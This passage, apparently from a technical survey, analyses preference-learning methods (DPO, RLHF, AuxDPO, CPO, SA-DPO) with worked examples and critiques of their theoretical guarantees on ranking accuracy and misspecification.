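$$-s\,\tanh\!\big[b\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau)-\tfrac12\big)\big]+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2.$$

An and colleagues prove that for a single pair, the gap that minimises the loss has the same sign as the majority preference. This doesn't establish Copeland's rule for three or more responses, because all the gaps must come from one set of scores. When $\lambda$ is large, the gaps stay small, the first term is nearly linear, and the loss becomes a least-squares fit that ranks responses by Borda count when all pairs are compared equally often. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the gaps grow until the first term saturates, and the loss favours the Kemeny ranking. In the running example, $b$ therefore ranks first under a strong penalty and $a$ under a weak one.

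An and colleagues tested both losses on synthetic preferences over 5, 7 or 9 alternatives, where each alternative had its own free score. Soft Copeland usually found the Copeland winner when majorities were clear, but was sensitive to near-ties. In the tests that mixed annotators with different preferences, Soft Kemeny always chose the alternative that beat every other by majority, if there was one. An and colleagues did not train a language model with either loss.

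## When the policy cannot express the true reward

DPO can be misspecified even if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, because the only scores it can give are

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

for some setting $\theta$ of the language model's parameters. Gopalan and colleagues call these the policy's implicit rewards. With $d$ parameters and $m$ possible pairs of prompts and responses, they form a surface of at most $d$ dimensions in an $m$-dimensional space. Since $m$ is far larger than $d$, the true reward will usually lie off that surface.

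With unlimited data, DPO then finds the point on the surface closest to the true reward in KL divergence, weighted by comparison frequencies. To see where that point lies, Gopalan and colleagues flatten the surface near the reference policy's parameters $\theta_0$:

$$r_\theta(x,y)\approx\beta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The approximation is good when $\beta$ is large, because a parameter change of only about $1/\beta$ then produces a score gap of a given size. The error in the scores grows with $\beta$ times the square of that change, so it is also about $1/\beta$.

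### How the best response loses probability

Their three-response example has true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference policy, and a trained policy with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are $t$, $-t$ and 0, where $t=\beta\theta$. The flattened surface is therefore exact for DPO here for any $\beta$.

The three pairs pull $t$ in different directions. The second response truly leads the first by 1, which the policy can match only with $t=-0.5$. The first leads the third by 1, which needs $t=1$. The second leads the third by 2, which needs $t=-2$. If $w_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, the DPO compromise solves

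$$2w_{12}\big[\sigma(2t)-\sigma(-1)\big]+w_{13}\big[\sigma(t)-\sigma(1)\big]+w_{23}\big[\sigma(t)-\sigma(-2)\big]=0.$$

The left side increases with $t$, so the solution is positive exactly when the left side is negative at $t=0$, which means $w_{13}>2w_{12}+1.65\,w_{23}$. If the other two pairs are equally common, comparisons of the first response with the third must make up more than about 65% of the data. Those comparisons correctly show that the first response is better than the third, but the policy can raise the first only by lowering the second, which is the best of the three.

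The table shows the result at $\beta=1$, where the reference policy has an average reward of 2.

| Comparisons in the data | $\theta$ | Probability of the best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all second against third | −2.00 | 0.87 | 2.75 |
| Nearly all first against second | −0.50 | 0.51 | 2.20 |
| All pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.48 | 2.17 |
| 50 of first against third, 5 of each other pair | 0.40 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
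| Nearly all first against third | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.85 |

Gopalan and colleagues report the third and fourth rows. In the fourth row, the best response ends up less likely than the worst, which has a probability of 0.32. The average reward is 2 plus the second response's probability minus the third's, so any positive $\theta$ lowers it below the starting policy's. A smaller $\beta$ makes the best response even less likely. At $\beta=0.1$, the same 60 comparisons give $\theta=4$, which puts 98% of the probability on the first response and 0.03% on the second.

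### Why two-stage RLHF avoids this failure

A reward model with a free score for each response recovers the true reward gaps from any mix of comparisons that connects the three responses. The second stage then maximizes the KL-regularized objective over the same one-parameter policy class. The reference policy belongs to that class and has zero divergence from itself, so the resulting policy's average reward is at least as high as the reference policy's.

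Gopalan and colleagues also work out the RLHF solution near the reference policy. For large $\beta$, it is

$$\theta^*-\theta_0\approx\frac1\beta F^{\dagger}g,\qquad g=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}\big],\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}^{\top}\big].$$

Here $g$ is the direction in which average reward rises fastest, and $F^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how quickly the policy's distribution changes with its parameters. To first order, average reward changes by $g^\top F^\dagger g/\beta$, which is never negative. In the example, $g=-1/3$ and $F=2/3$, so $\theta$ moves to $-1/(2\beta)$ and the best response gains probability.

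The guarantee requires the learned reward to be right and the optimizer to find the global optimum. At $\beta=0.1$, the objective in the example has two local maxima, near $\theta=-20$ and $\theta=10$. Gradient ascent from the reference policy climbs to the one near $\theta=-20$, which puts almost all the probability on the best response. If a developer ran DPO on the 60 comparisons and then started reinforcement learning from the result, at $\theta=4$, gradient ascent would climb to the wrong maximum, near $\theta=10$.

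RLHF's local step weights responses by how often the reference policy produces them, while DPO weights pairs by how often annotators compare them. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy and the reward gaps are small, DPO is approximately a least-squares fit with the same weights as RLHF, so the two methods give similar results. In the example, the reference policy is uniform and would produce the three pairs equally often. With those frequencies, DPO gives $t=-0.43$, close to the local RLHF value of −0.5. The reversal occurs only when the comparisons differ a lot from what the reference policy would generate, which can happen when a developer uses a public dataset of other models' responses.

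Large reward gaps can lead RLHF and DPO to different policies even without such a mismatch. Suppose the exponents in the policy are $3\theta$, $-\theta$ and $-2\theta$, the rewards are 2, 7 and 0, and all pairs are equally common. For large $\beta$, RLHF lowers $\theta$, but DPO raises it and reduces average reward, because the logistic curve gives a reward lead of 5 little more weight than a lead of 2. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF can be strictly better than DPO when pairs come from the reference policy. It also shows that online DPO, which draws new pairs from the policy as it trains, does not always close this performance gap.

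### When the reward model is restricted too

It is also an assumption that the reward model can express the true reward. Shi and colleagues compare the methods assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization, and judge each final policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
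| **Policy class does not** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

In the last cell, the methods tie if the reward model can express exactly the policy's implicit rewards and nothing else. In the three-response example, such a reward model can only give scores of the form $t$, $-t$ and 0. It fits the same $t$ as DPO, so reinforcement learning returns the same policy and loses the same reward. Online DPO can beat both methods in this case. When one class of rewards contains the other, Shi and colleagues construct examples where each method wins, so a more flexible model doesn't guarantee a better result.

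They argue that the policy is the likelier of the two to be too small. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a language model chooses one token at a time. To match the optimum, its probabilities after each token must reflect

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over all the ways the reference policy might finish the response. If the reward depends only on whether a goldfish poem ends with a rhyme, the reward model can check the last lines. The policy needs to know which opening words tend to lead to a rhyme.

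Their experiments used GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and treated an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was restricted and the reward model was perfect. DPO did better when the reward model was restricted, whether or not the policy was too. These results match the table, but the "perfect" reward model was the classifier itself, and developers learning from human comparisons don't have the true reward.

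Shi and colleagues also claim that reward models need less data than DPO, even when nothing is misspecified. In a constructed two-token task, the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error of a reward model limited to $k$ features shrinks roughly as $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks no faster than $d/n$. But finding the best $k$ features is computationally hard, and the bound for their efficient alternative is $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. They prove the lower limit on DPO's error only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, and at those sample sizes the efficient method's bound is worse than DPO's. *DDO-RM* (2026), a paper on improving policies with a learned reward model, cautions that the strongest separations rest on stylized constructions, and relies only on the weaker point that a reward can be simpler to learn than a policy.

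### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified loss that aims for the RLHF solution without training a reward model. It uses the fact that the local RLHF step depends on the reward only through $g$. Adding a score $\delta(x,y)$ to the reward of every response therefore doesn't change the RLHF policy if $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}]=0$.

AuxDPO therefore lets training choose such extra scores along with the policy. The score gap inside DPO's logistic loss becomes

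$$r_\theta(x,y^w)-r_\theta(x,y^l)+\delta(x,y^w)-\delta(x,y^l).$$

The extra scores $\delta$ account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. Together, $\theta$ and $\delta$ can fit every preference probability exactly, so the comparison frequencies no longer affect the answer. After training, the developer discards $\delta$ and keeps the policy.

In the three-response example, the constraint gives the first two responses the same extra score, $\delta$. With the third response's extra score set to zero, the total scores are $t+\delta$, $-t+\delta$ and 0. These must equal the true rewards relative to the third response, which are 1, 2 and 0, so $\delta=1.5$ and $t=-0.5$, which is the local RLHF solution. In the paper's bandit experiment, AuxDPO reaches $\theta=-0.50$ and an average reward of 2.20 with both the balanced and the unbalanced data. IPO's average reward is 2.03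 with balanced data and 1.97 with unbalanced data, so its squared loss only partly prevents the damage.

For language models, AuxDPO stores two extra scores per training comparison and replaces the constraint with a penalty on

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\delta(x_i,y_i^w)\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_i^w\mid x_i)+\delta(x_i,y_i^l)\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_i^l\mid x_i)\big]\Big\|^2.$$

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The untrained model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. They also measured how often three models gave the better response the higher probability, using two benchmarks and both kinds of training data. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve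 comparisons. It reserved about 81 GiB of memory on most GPUs, against 26 GiB for DPO.

These gains are substantial, but it isn't clear that they come from the mechanism in the theory. In the theory, every possible response has an extra score, and there are far more responses than parameters, so many combinations of extra scores satisfy the constraint. A training batch, however, has only a few dozen gradients in a space of eight billion dimensions. These will almost always be linearly independent, in which case the constraint forces every extra score to zero and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The implementation avoids this "trivial solution" by rewarding larger extra scores, up to a cap of 1, and accepting some violation of the constraint. Training can also lower the loss by giving each winner a positive extra score and each loser a negative one, which would weaken the pressure on the policy and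 might act as a regularizer.

The theory predicts that AuxDPO's advantage is largest when few parameters are trainable. Gopalan and colleagues find a clear advantage when they train only the last layer or a small low-rank adapter added to the weights. But AuxDPO also does better when they train every parameter, which is when a lack of capacity should matter least.

### A claim that DPO and RLHF are only conditionally equivalent

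Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods can differ even without a restricted policy class. Write $\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y^w\mid x)-\log\pi(y^l\mid x)$ for a policy's log-probability lead for the preferred response. If the true reward gap is $\Delta r$, the optimal RLHF policy has

$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

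According to Yang and colleagues, DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the optimal policy makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one for every pair in the data. This condition fails when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. They say that DPO then optimises for improvement over the reference policy instead of agreement with human preferences. Its loss can fall while the policy still favours the rejected response, and its gradient weakens before the policy comes to favour the preferred one.

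The last two observations are correct, but the condition doesn't determine whether the methods agree. An appendix to the paper acknowledges that the substitution behind DPO works whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$. The argument for different optima assumes that the same response wins every time, so DPO keeps raising its probability relative to the other's without limit. Under Bradley–Terry, the other response sometimes wins. The expected DPO loss is then lowest when $\beta(\delta_\pi-\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})=\Delta r$, which is exactly the RLHF optimum for any reference policy. If one response always wins, DPO has no finite optimum even when the condition holds, and a flexible reward model has the same problem.

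The remaining complaint is about the KL-regularized objective. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer a response that the reference policy produces a thousand times less often than the alternative. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy still produces it about 17 times less often. Yang and colleagues note that RLHF does this too, because it is meant to trade off reward against divergence.

They find that the condition fails for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. Length alone could produce a failure rate near 50% if preferred responses were longer about half the time, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so a long answer is usually less likely than a short one regardless of quality. Under the reference policy, the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities has a standard deviation of 46.7, while the average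 correction from the reward is only 0.20.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), requires each recorded winner to lead by an additional margin:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta(\delta_{\pi_\theta}-\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})-\gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The margin is largest for responses that the reference policy rarely produces. If it were computed from the probabilities of whole responses, it would be enormous at the paper's setting of $\gamma=0.25$, so the experiments presumably use some normalized probability. A margin also exaggerates narrow majorities. If annotators compared only $a$ and $b$ in the running example, the 55% preference for $a$ would produce a score lead of about 2.5 with a margin of 4, compared with 0.20 without one.

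On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers with those of a baseline model, CPO's length-controlled win rate was 26.6% and DPO's was 25.1%. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. The difference on AlpacaEval 2 was much larger, 27.6% against 17.2%, when Yang and colleagues first damaged the reference policy by training it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. So a larger margin can help when the reference policy is poor, though this doesn't show that DPO had failed to find the RLHF optimum.

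### From three responses to large models

The linear approximation is least reliable at the values of $\beta$ that developers use. In the three-response example at $\beta=1$, it puts the RLHF solution at $\theta=-0.5$, where the average reward is 2.20. The true optimum is about −1.0, where the average reward is 2.42. At $\beta=0.1$, the approximation gives −5, but the optimum is near −20. The direction is right in both cases, but AuxDPO's guarantee applies to the approximate solution.

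The example also has one parameter and unlimited comparisons, while a large language model has far more parameters than training comparisons. Such a model can usually fit almost any set of scores on its training responses, so a restricted policy class may not raise the training loss. The restriction matters for the much larger number of responses that nobody compared, where its effects are hard to distinguish from ordinary generalization errors. It should matter more when a developer trains a small adapter or stops training too early to reach most parameter settings.

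Shi and colleagues list larger studies whose results fit their predictions, including one with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model in which online training did little to improve DPO. A more direct test would hold the annotators' preferences constant, change only how often each kind of pair appears, and check whether DPO's policy reverses while RLHF's does not. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Gopalan and colleagues ran that test on a language model.

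## Whether a lower loss means fewer ranking errors

When the loss falls, the fitted preference probabilities may be moving closer to the rates at which annotators choose, the model may be giving the majority's choice a probability above 0.5 on more pairs, or the language model may be writing better text. One can improve without the others. For example, a model that predicts 0.51 for every majority favourite ranks the majority's choice higher on every pair, but its probability is badly wrong on a pair that annotators split 95 to 5.

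Wills and colleagues measure agreement with the majority by *contextual preference accuracy*, the share of annotators' choices that go to the higher-scored response, with half credit for a tie. For DPO, this is how often training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. Both responses can become less likely while this accuracy rises, so higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the generated text is better.

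### What each loss recovers from one pair

If the first response in a pair is preferred with probability $p$ and its score exceeds the second's by $m$, the expected loss is $p\,\ell(m)+(1-p)\,\ell(-m)$. For each loss, we find the $m$ that minimizes this expression by setting the derivative to zero or, for the hinge loss, by checking the corners.

| Loss | $\ell(m)$ | Best lead | At $p=0.55$ | At $p=0.95$ |
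|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.20 | 2.94 |
| Squared (IPO, up to scale) | $(1-m)^2$ | $2p-1$ | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0,1-m)$ | 1 if $p>\frac12$, −1 if $p<\frac12$ | 1 | 1 |

The best lead under each loss has the right sign, so it tells a developer which response the majority prefers. The developer can also recover $p$ from the best lead under the logistic or squared loss, but not under the hinge loss.

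A loss with this sign property is *calibrated*. Kallus cites the general rule that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope. At $m=0$ the expected loss has slope $(2p-1)\,\ell'(0)$. If $p$ is above one half, this slope is negative, so by convexity the minimum is at a positive lead. A predictor that can choose the lead on every pair separately therefore maximizes accuracy when it minimizes the expected loss, a property called *Fisher consistency*.

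An and colleagues point out that calibration on a pair doesn't determine how a loss ranks several responses. In the running example, when every pair is compared equally often, the squared loss scores $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 0.47, 0.63 and 0. The hinge loss scores them at 1, 1 and 0, and the logistic loss also puts $b$ first. None of these calibrated losses puts $a$ alone at the top, although each would rank $a$ above $b$ if those were the only two responses.

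### What the excess loss guarantees

Let the *excess loss* be the amount by which a model's expected logistic loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every preference probability. Wills and colleagues prove that

$$\text{best accuracy}-\text{accuracy}\;\le\;\sqrt{2\times\text{excess loss}}.$$

The proof starts with a single pair. If the model ranks the pair against the majority, its accuracy on that pair is $|2p-1|$ lower than if it had ranked with the majority. The predicted probability $q$ is then on the other side of one half from $p$, so $|2p-1|\le 2|p-q|$. Pinsker's inequality gives $|p-q|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)/2}$, and this KL divergence is the pair's excess loss. Averaging over pairs preserves the bound because the square root is concave.

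In the running example, a predictor that picks the majority choice for every pair has an accuracy of (0.55 + 0.95 + 0.60)/3 = 0.700. The equal-frequency logistic fit ranks $a$ and $b$ in the wrong order, which lowers its accuracy by 0.033 to 0.667. Its excess loss is about 0.059, so the inequality allows a drop of up to 0.34, about ten times the actual drop. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore only 0.36, which is lower than the 0.50 expected from coin flips.

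The bound is loose in the running example because about half of the excess loss comes from comparing $b$ with $c$, where the fit predicts 0.81 instead of 0.95 but still picks the right response. The total excess loss doesn't distinguish underconfident correct predictions from wrong ones. The constant in the bound doesn't cause the looseness, since the same bound can be nearly exact. For example, if a model gives 0.499 to a response that 55% of annotators prefer, its excess loss is about 0.005, and the bound and the lost accuracy are both 0.10.

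A developer can't use the inequality to certify a trained model. Guaranteeing accuracy within one percentage point of the best possible would require an excess below 0.00005, and the developer can't calculate the excess from the training loss. The inequality is useful in theory because it implies that accuracy approaches its best value if the excess approaches zero. Wills and colleagues use it to turn their bounds on the loss, including the one from triangle curl, into bounds on accuracy.

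The bound is tighter when no pair is nearly evenly split. If every majority leads by at least $\tau$, meaning $|2p-1|\ge\tau$, the same argument bounds the lost accuracy by twice the excess loss divided by $\tau$. With $\tau=0.2$ and an excess loss of 0.0001, the bound is 0.001 instead of 0.014.

Extending such guarantees from ranking error to policy error weakens them. For pairs-of-pairs DPO, Kallus notes that an excess loss of $\epsilon$ gives a ranking error of order $\sqrt\epsilon$, which in turn gives a policy error of order $\epsilon^{1/4}$. Reducing the excess loss by a factor of 10,000 therefore reduces the bound on the policy error by only a factor of 10.

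### When the model can't choose each lead separately

Wills and colleagues' inequality holds for any predictor, including DPO. Fisher consistency also requires that the predictor can set each lead without affecting the others. A predictor based on scores can't do this, because A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C.

As a result, a worse ranking can have a lower loss than a better one that the same model could express. In the running example, scores that put $a$ narrowly above $b$ reach the best accuracy of 0.700, with a logistic loss as low as about 0.587. The minimum loss over all scores is 0.579, but the scores that reach it put $b$ above $a$, which adds a ranking error.

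Consistency results for restricted classes are meant to account for this. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) compares a predictor with the best one in its class $H$, such as networks of a given size. Its bounds also apply at a finite excess loss, not only in the limit. They contain a *minimizability gap*, which is the class's lowest average loss minus the average of the lowest losses it could reach on each pair alone. For free scores in the running example, this gap is 0.579 − 0.520 = 0.059. The logistic fit already has the lowest training loss in its class, but because of the gap, the bound on its lost accuracy is still 0.34.

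### A negative theorem about near-identical responses

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that for neural networks no such bound can be informative. Their theorem assumes a class of scoring functions with these properties:

- For any pair, some function in the class ranks it correctly.
- The class includes the function that scores everything zero.
- For any $\varepsilon>0$, there are two different responses to some prompt whose scores no function in the class separates by $\varepsilon$ or more. Mohri and Zhong call this *equicontinuity*, though their condition is weaker than the usual one.

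Suppose a bound $\Gamma$ limits lost accuracy in terms of excess loss, with minimizability gaps included, for every function in the class and every distribution of comparisons. If $\Gamma$ is non-decreasing and continuous at zero, it must be at least 1 everywhere. Since accuracy can't fall by more than 1, such a bound gives no information.

The proof uses one pair of responses whose scores differ by at most a small $\varepsilon$ under any function in the class, and supposes that annotators always prefer the second. Some function in the class ranks them correctly, so the lowest possible ranking error is 0. The zero function gives a tie, which Mohri and Zhong count as a vote for the first response, so its ranking error is 1. Its logistic loss is $\log 2$, and the best function's loss is at least $\log(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two losses differ by at most 0.005. As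 $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this difference approaches 0, while the zero function's ranking error stays at 1.

*Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) had proved a similar result for linear scores and neural networks. Its remedy was to let the model decline to rank some pairs.

Counting a tie as an error shortens the proof but isn't essential. With half credit for ties, the same example shows only that $\Gamma$ is at least one half. But if the class also contains a function that scores the first response very slightly higher, that function has an error of 1 and almost the same loss, so the original conclusion still holds.

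A bigger limitation is that the bound covers the worst case over distributions. It must hold even for a dataset made up entirely of one pair that the model can barely separate but annotators all rank the same way. If such pairs make up 2% of real comparisons, they can reduce accuracy by at most 0.02. Annotators are also often close to evenly split between near-synonyms, so a wrong choice there does little harm. The main risk comes from pairs that are clearly different to people but that the model can barely separate, such as two medical answers that differ by the word "not".

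The equicontinuity condition also probably does not hold for large language models. It fails if the weights are unlimited and the model can multiply all its scores by any constant, because the model can then turn a small difference between two scores into a large one. It also fails when the number of possible responses is finite, as it is when their length is capped. Mohri and Zhong prove a positive result for a finite set of comparisons with consistent, deterministic labels, provided that the model can rank them all correctly and scale its scores. The theorem that requires equicontinuity therefore applies best to models with bounded scores on continuous inputs.

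Their abstract makes a stronger claim than the theorem, that ranking error can stay high even when the loss reaches zero. This is impossible with the logistic loss. Every misranked or tied record has a loss of at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so the share of misranked records is at most the average loss divided by 0.69. In the proof's example, the loss is near 0.69, and only its excess over the best loss available to that class approaches zero.

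The theorem shows that a nearly minimal DPO loss doesn't guarantee a nearly minimal number of ranking errors. It doesn't imply that DPO ranks badly on ordinary data. A developer can check how well a particular model ranks by counting its errors on held-out comparisons.

### Whether a margin restores the guarantee

Mohri and Zhong first restore a guarantee by requiring every scoring function in the class to separate every pair by at least $\gamma$. The lost accuracy is then at most the excess logistic loss divided by $\beta\gamma$, again with minimizability gaps included. Few networks can meet this requirement, because a network's score gap passes through zero somewhere between prompts where it prefers one response and prompts where it prefers the other.

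They therefore put the margin $\gamma$ into the loss by replacing $\ell(m)$ with $\ell(m-\gamma)$, where $m$ is the recorded winner's lead. The shifted loss on a misranked record is at least $\ell(-\gamma)$, so the ranking error is at most the average shifted loss divided by $\ell(-\gamma)$. Their theorem is a rearrangement of this inequality.

This doesn't prove their claim that a margin is necessary, because the inequality still holds at $\gamma=0$, where it becomes the division by 0.69 above. A margin also doesn't solve the problem with the near-identical pair. If the class can separate the two responses by at most 0.01, a margin of 1 lowers the bound on the ranking error only to 0.994. The bound moves the problem into a term called the margin approximation gap.

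This margin, like the one in constrained preference optimization, exaggerates narrow majorities. With $\gamma=0.7$, the best lead for a 55% preference is 0.30 instead of 0.20. The lead still has the right sign, but $\sigma(m)$ no longer gives the preference probability.

#### Ranking losses by their tails

Suppose that a model's score gaps can't exceed $K$ and the margin is larger than that. The approximation gap is then at least

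$$\frac{\ell(K-\gamma)}{\ell(-\gamma)},$$

if the class can rank every pair correctly. Mohri and Zhong compare losses by this ratio and prefer a small one. For $K=1$ and $\gamma=2$, it is 0.62 for the logistic loss, 0.44 for the squared hinge $\max(0,1-m)^2$ and 0.30 for the cubic hinge $\max(0,1-m)^3$. Losses that grow faster on wrong answers do better. For losses that level off, the ratio approaches 1 as the margin grows.

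This order assumes correct labels. When a record is mislabelled and the true winner's score is 2 higher, the logistic loss is 2.1 and the cubic hinge loss is 27, so a few bad labels can dominate training. The order also doesn't cover preferences without a common score. With equal frequencies in the running example, the cubic hinge gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ scores of about 0.26, 0.36 and 0, so $b$ still ranks first.

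They tested the order on HH-RLHF with a margin of 1 and a small low-rank adapter. Accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. Estimates suggest that more than a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels are noise, so 99.7% is implausibly high for unseen comparisons. These accuracies probably measure how closely each loss fits its training labels, including the wrong ones.

#### Structure-aware DPO

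A fixed margin demands as much separation between two paraphrases as between a good answer and a bad one. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) scales the margin with a distance $\Delta(y,y')$ between the responses, such as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m-\tau\,\Delta(y^w,y^l)\big),$$

where $m$ is the winner's lead in DPO's scores. The formal guarantee covers a version that divides each record's loss by $\ell(-\tau\Delta)$, which this training objective doesn't do.

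Mohri and Zhong compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, which drops the reference policy and uses a fixed margin. They trained Llama-3-8B on 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and Qwen2.5-7B on the DPO-Mix-7k dataset, with five runs of each. They split the test pairs at the median semantic distance into distinct and ambiguous halves. The table gives ranking accuracy.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
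|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 0.766 | 0.780 | 0.790 |
| UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 0.716 | 0.722 | 0.734 |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous 20% | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.700 |
| DPO-Mix, distinct | 0.774 | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| DPO-Mix, ambiguous | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.746 |

SA-DPO's gains on the two halves are small but consistent, about 2 points over DPO and 1 over SimPO. The 11-point gain on the most ambiguous pairs is harder to interpret. If those pairs make up at least a fifth of the ambiguous half, they alone would raise its average by at least 2.2 points. The average rose by only 1.8, so SA-DPO would have to have done slightly worse than DPO on the other ambiguous pairs.

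The comparison also lacks DPO with a fixed margin, which would show whether adapting the margin helps. On 200 prompts, an automatic judge preferred SA-DPO's text to DPO's 58.5% of the time. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 65%.

A smaller test used 100 pairs of near-identical responses. DPO's loss stalled at 0.17, while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. Mohri and Zhong take this as evidence that DPO forces a margin between such responses, but ordinary DPO has no margin. The average score gap was 1.7 under DPO and 6.3 under SA-DPO, so SA-DPO reached its lower loss by separating the responses more, which is the opposite of its stated purpose.

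### When a new comparison is sure to help

Annotators might reasonably expect that choosing a response will improve its standing. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, prove a version of this for DPO that doesn't need Bradley–Terry to be true. Suppose that training has reached a strict local minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. Add a comparison in which $y$ beats $z$, give it a small weight $\varepsilon$, and move to the new minimum nearby. The lead $m$ of $y$ over $z$ then changes by approximately

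$$\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\;g^\top H^{-1}g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the lead with respect to the parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Every factor is positive unless $g$ is zero, so the lead grows. How annotators produced the other labels affects $H$ and $m$ but can't change the sign.

The proof requires a smooth loss that always falls as the lead grows. The hinge fails this requirement because it isn't smooth. IPO's squared loss fails it because it pulls the lead towards a target, so a new vote for $y$ can reduce a lead that is already above the target. Bareilles and colleagues extend the result to any number of added comparisons when the scores are linear in the parameters, the loss is convex and the penalty is strongly convex. Large networks usually have flat directions in which $H$ is zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

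*The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) proves the same kind of monotonicity for a method that combines comparisons with ratings. It also identifies when a graded comparison helps. A result stronger than the model predicted widens the score gap, and a weaker one narrows it. The same reasoning explains why extra comparisons of $a$ with $b$ help $a$ in the running example, where $a$ wins 55% of them but the equal-frequency fit predicts 41%.

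The guarantee covers only the lead of $y$ over $z$. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which scores are linear in two features, and responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have features (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). A vote for $a$ over $b$ lowers the weight on the first feature. The score of $b$ falls twice as much as that of $a$, but $a$ also falls relative to $c$. If the first feature counts jokes, a vote for a poem with one joke over a poem with two also lowers the one-joke poem's score relative to that of a poem with none.

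This can't happen with free scores and a suitable penalty, because a vote for $y$ then improves $y$'s position relative to every other response. Fageot and colleagues also prove that $y$'s own score can't fall for certain embeddings, including ones that sort responses into separate categories. Bareilles and colleagues think such conditions are unlikely to hold for language models. When they trained six Llama models on UltraFeedback with DPO, a gradient step sometimes lowered the chosen response's score and sometimes raised the rejected one's.

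### From rankings to generated text

A language model generates text from its own probabilities, not from their ratio to the reference policy's. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how often a tuned model gives the preferred response the higher raw probability. Most models did so for less than 60% of pairs on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42% on AlpacaFarm, or 54% after adjusting for length.

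Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect optimization would have given a ranking accuracy of at least 90% without the length adjustment. That estimate is probably too high, because the calculation counts a preference as certain when a few raters happened to agree on it. They also found that DPO rarely corrects a pair that the reference model ranks in the wrong order. Raw ranking accuracy rose with the win rate of the generated text early in training, but the two moved in opposite directions once the model differed greatly from the reference model.

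Fewer ranking errors in a reward model also don't guarantee better training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains how an extra error can even help. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the best, reinforcement learning first concentrates on it and then stalls, because the gradient nearly vanishes once one response has almost all the probability. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids the stall and reaches the best response sooner.

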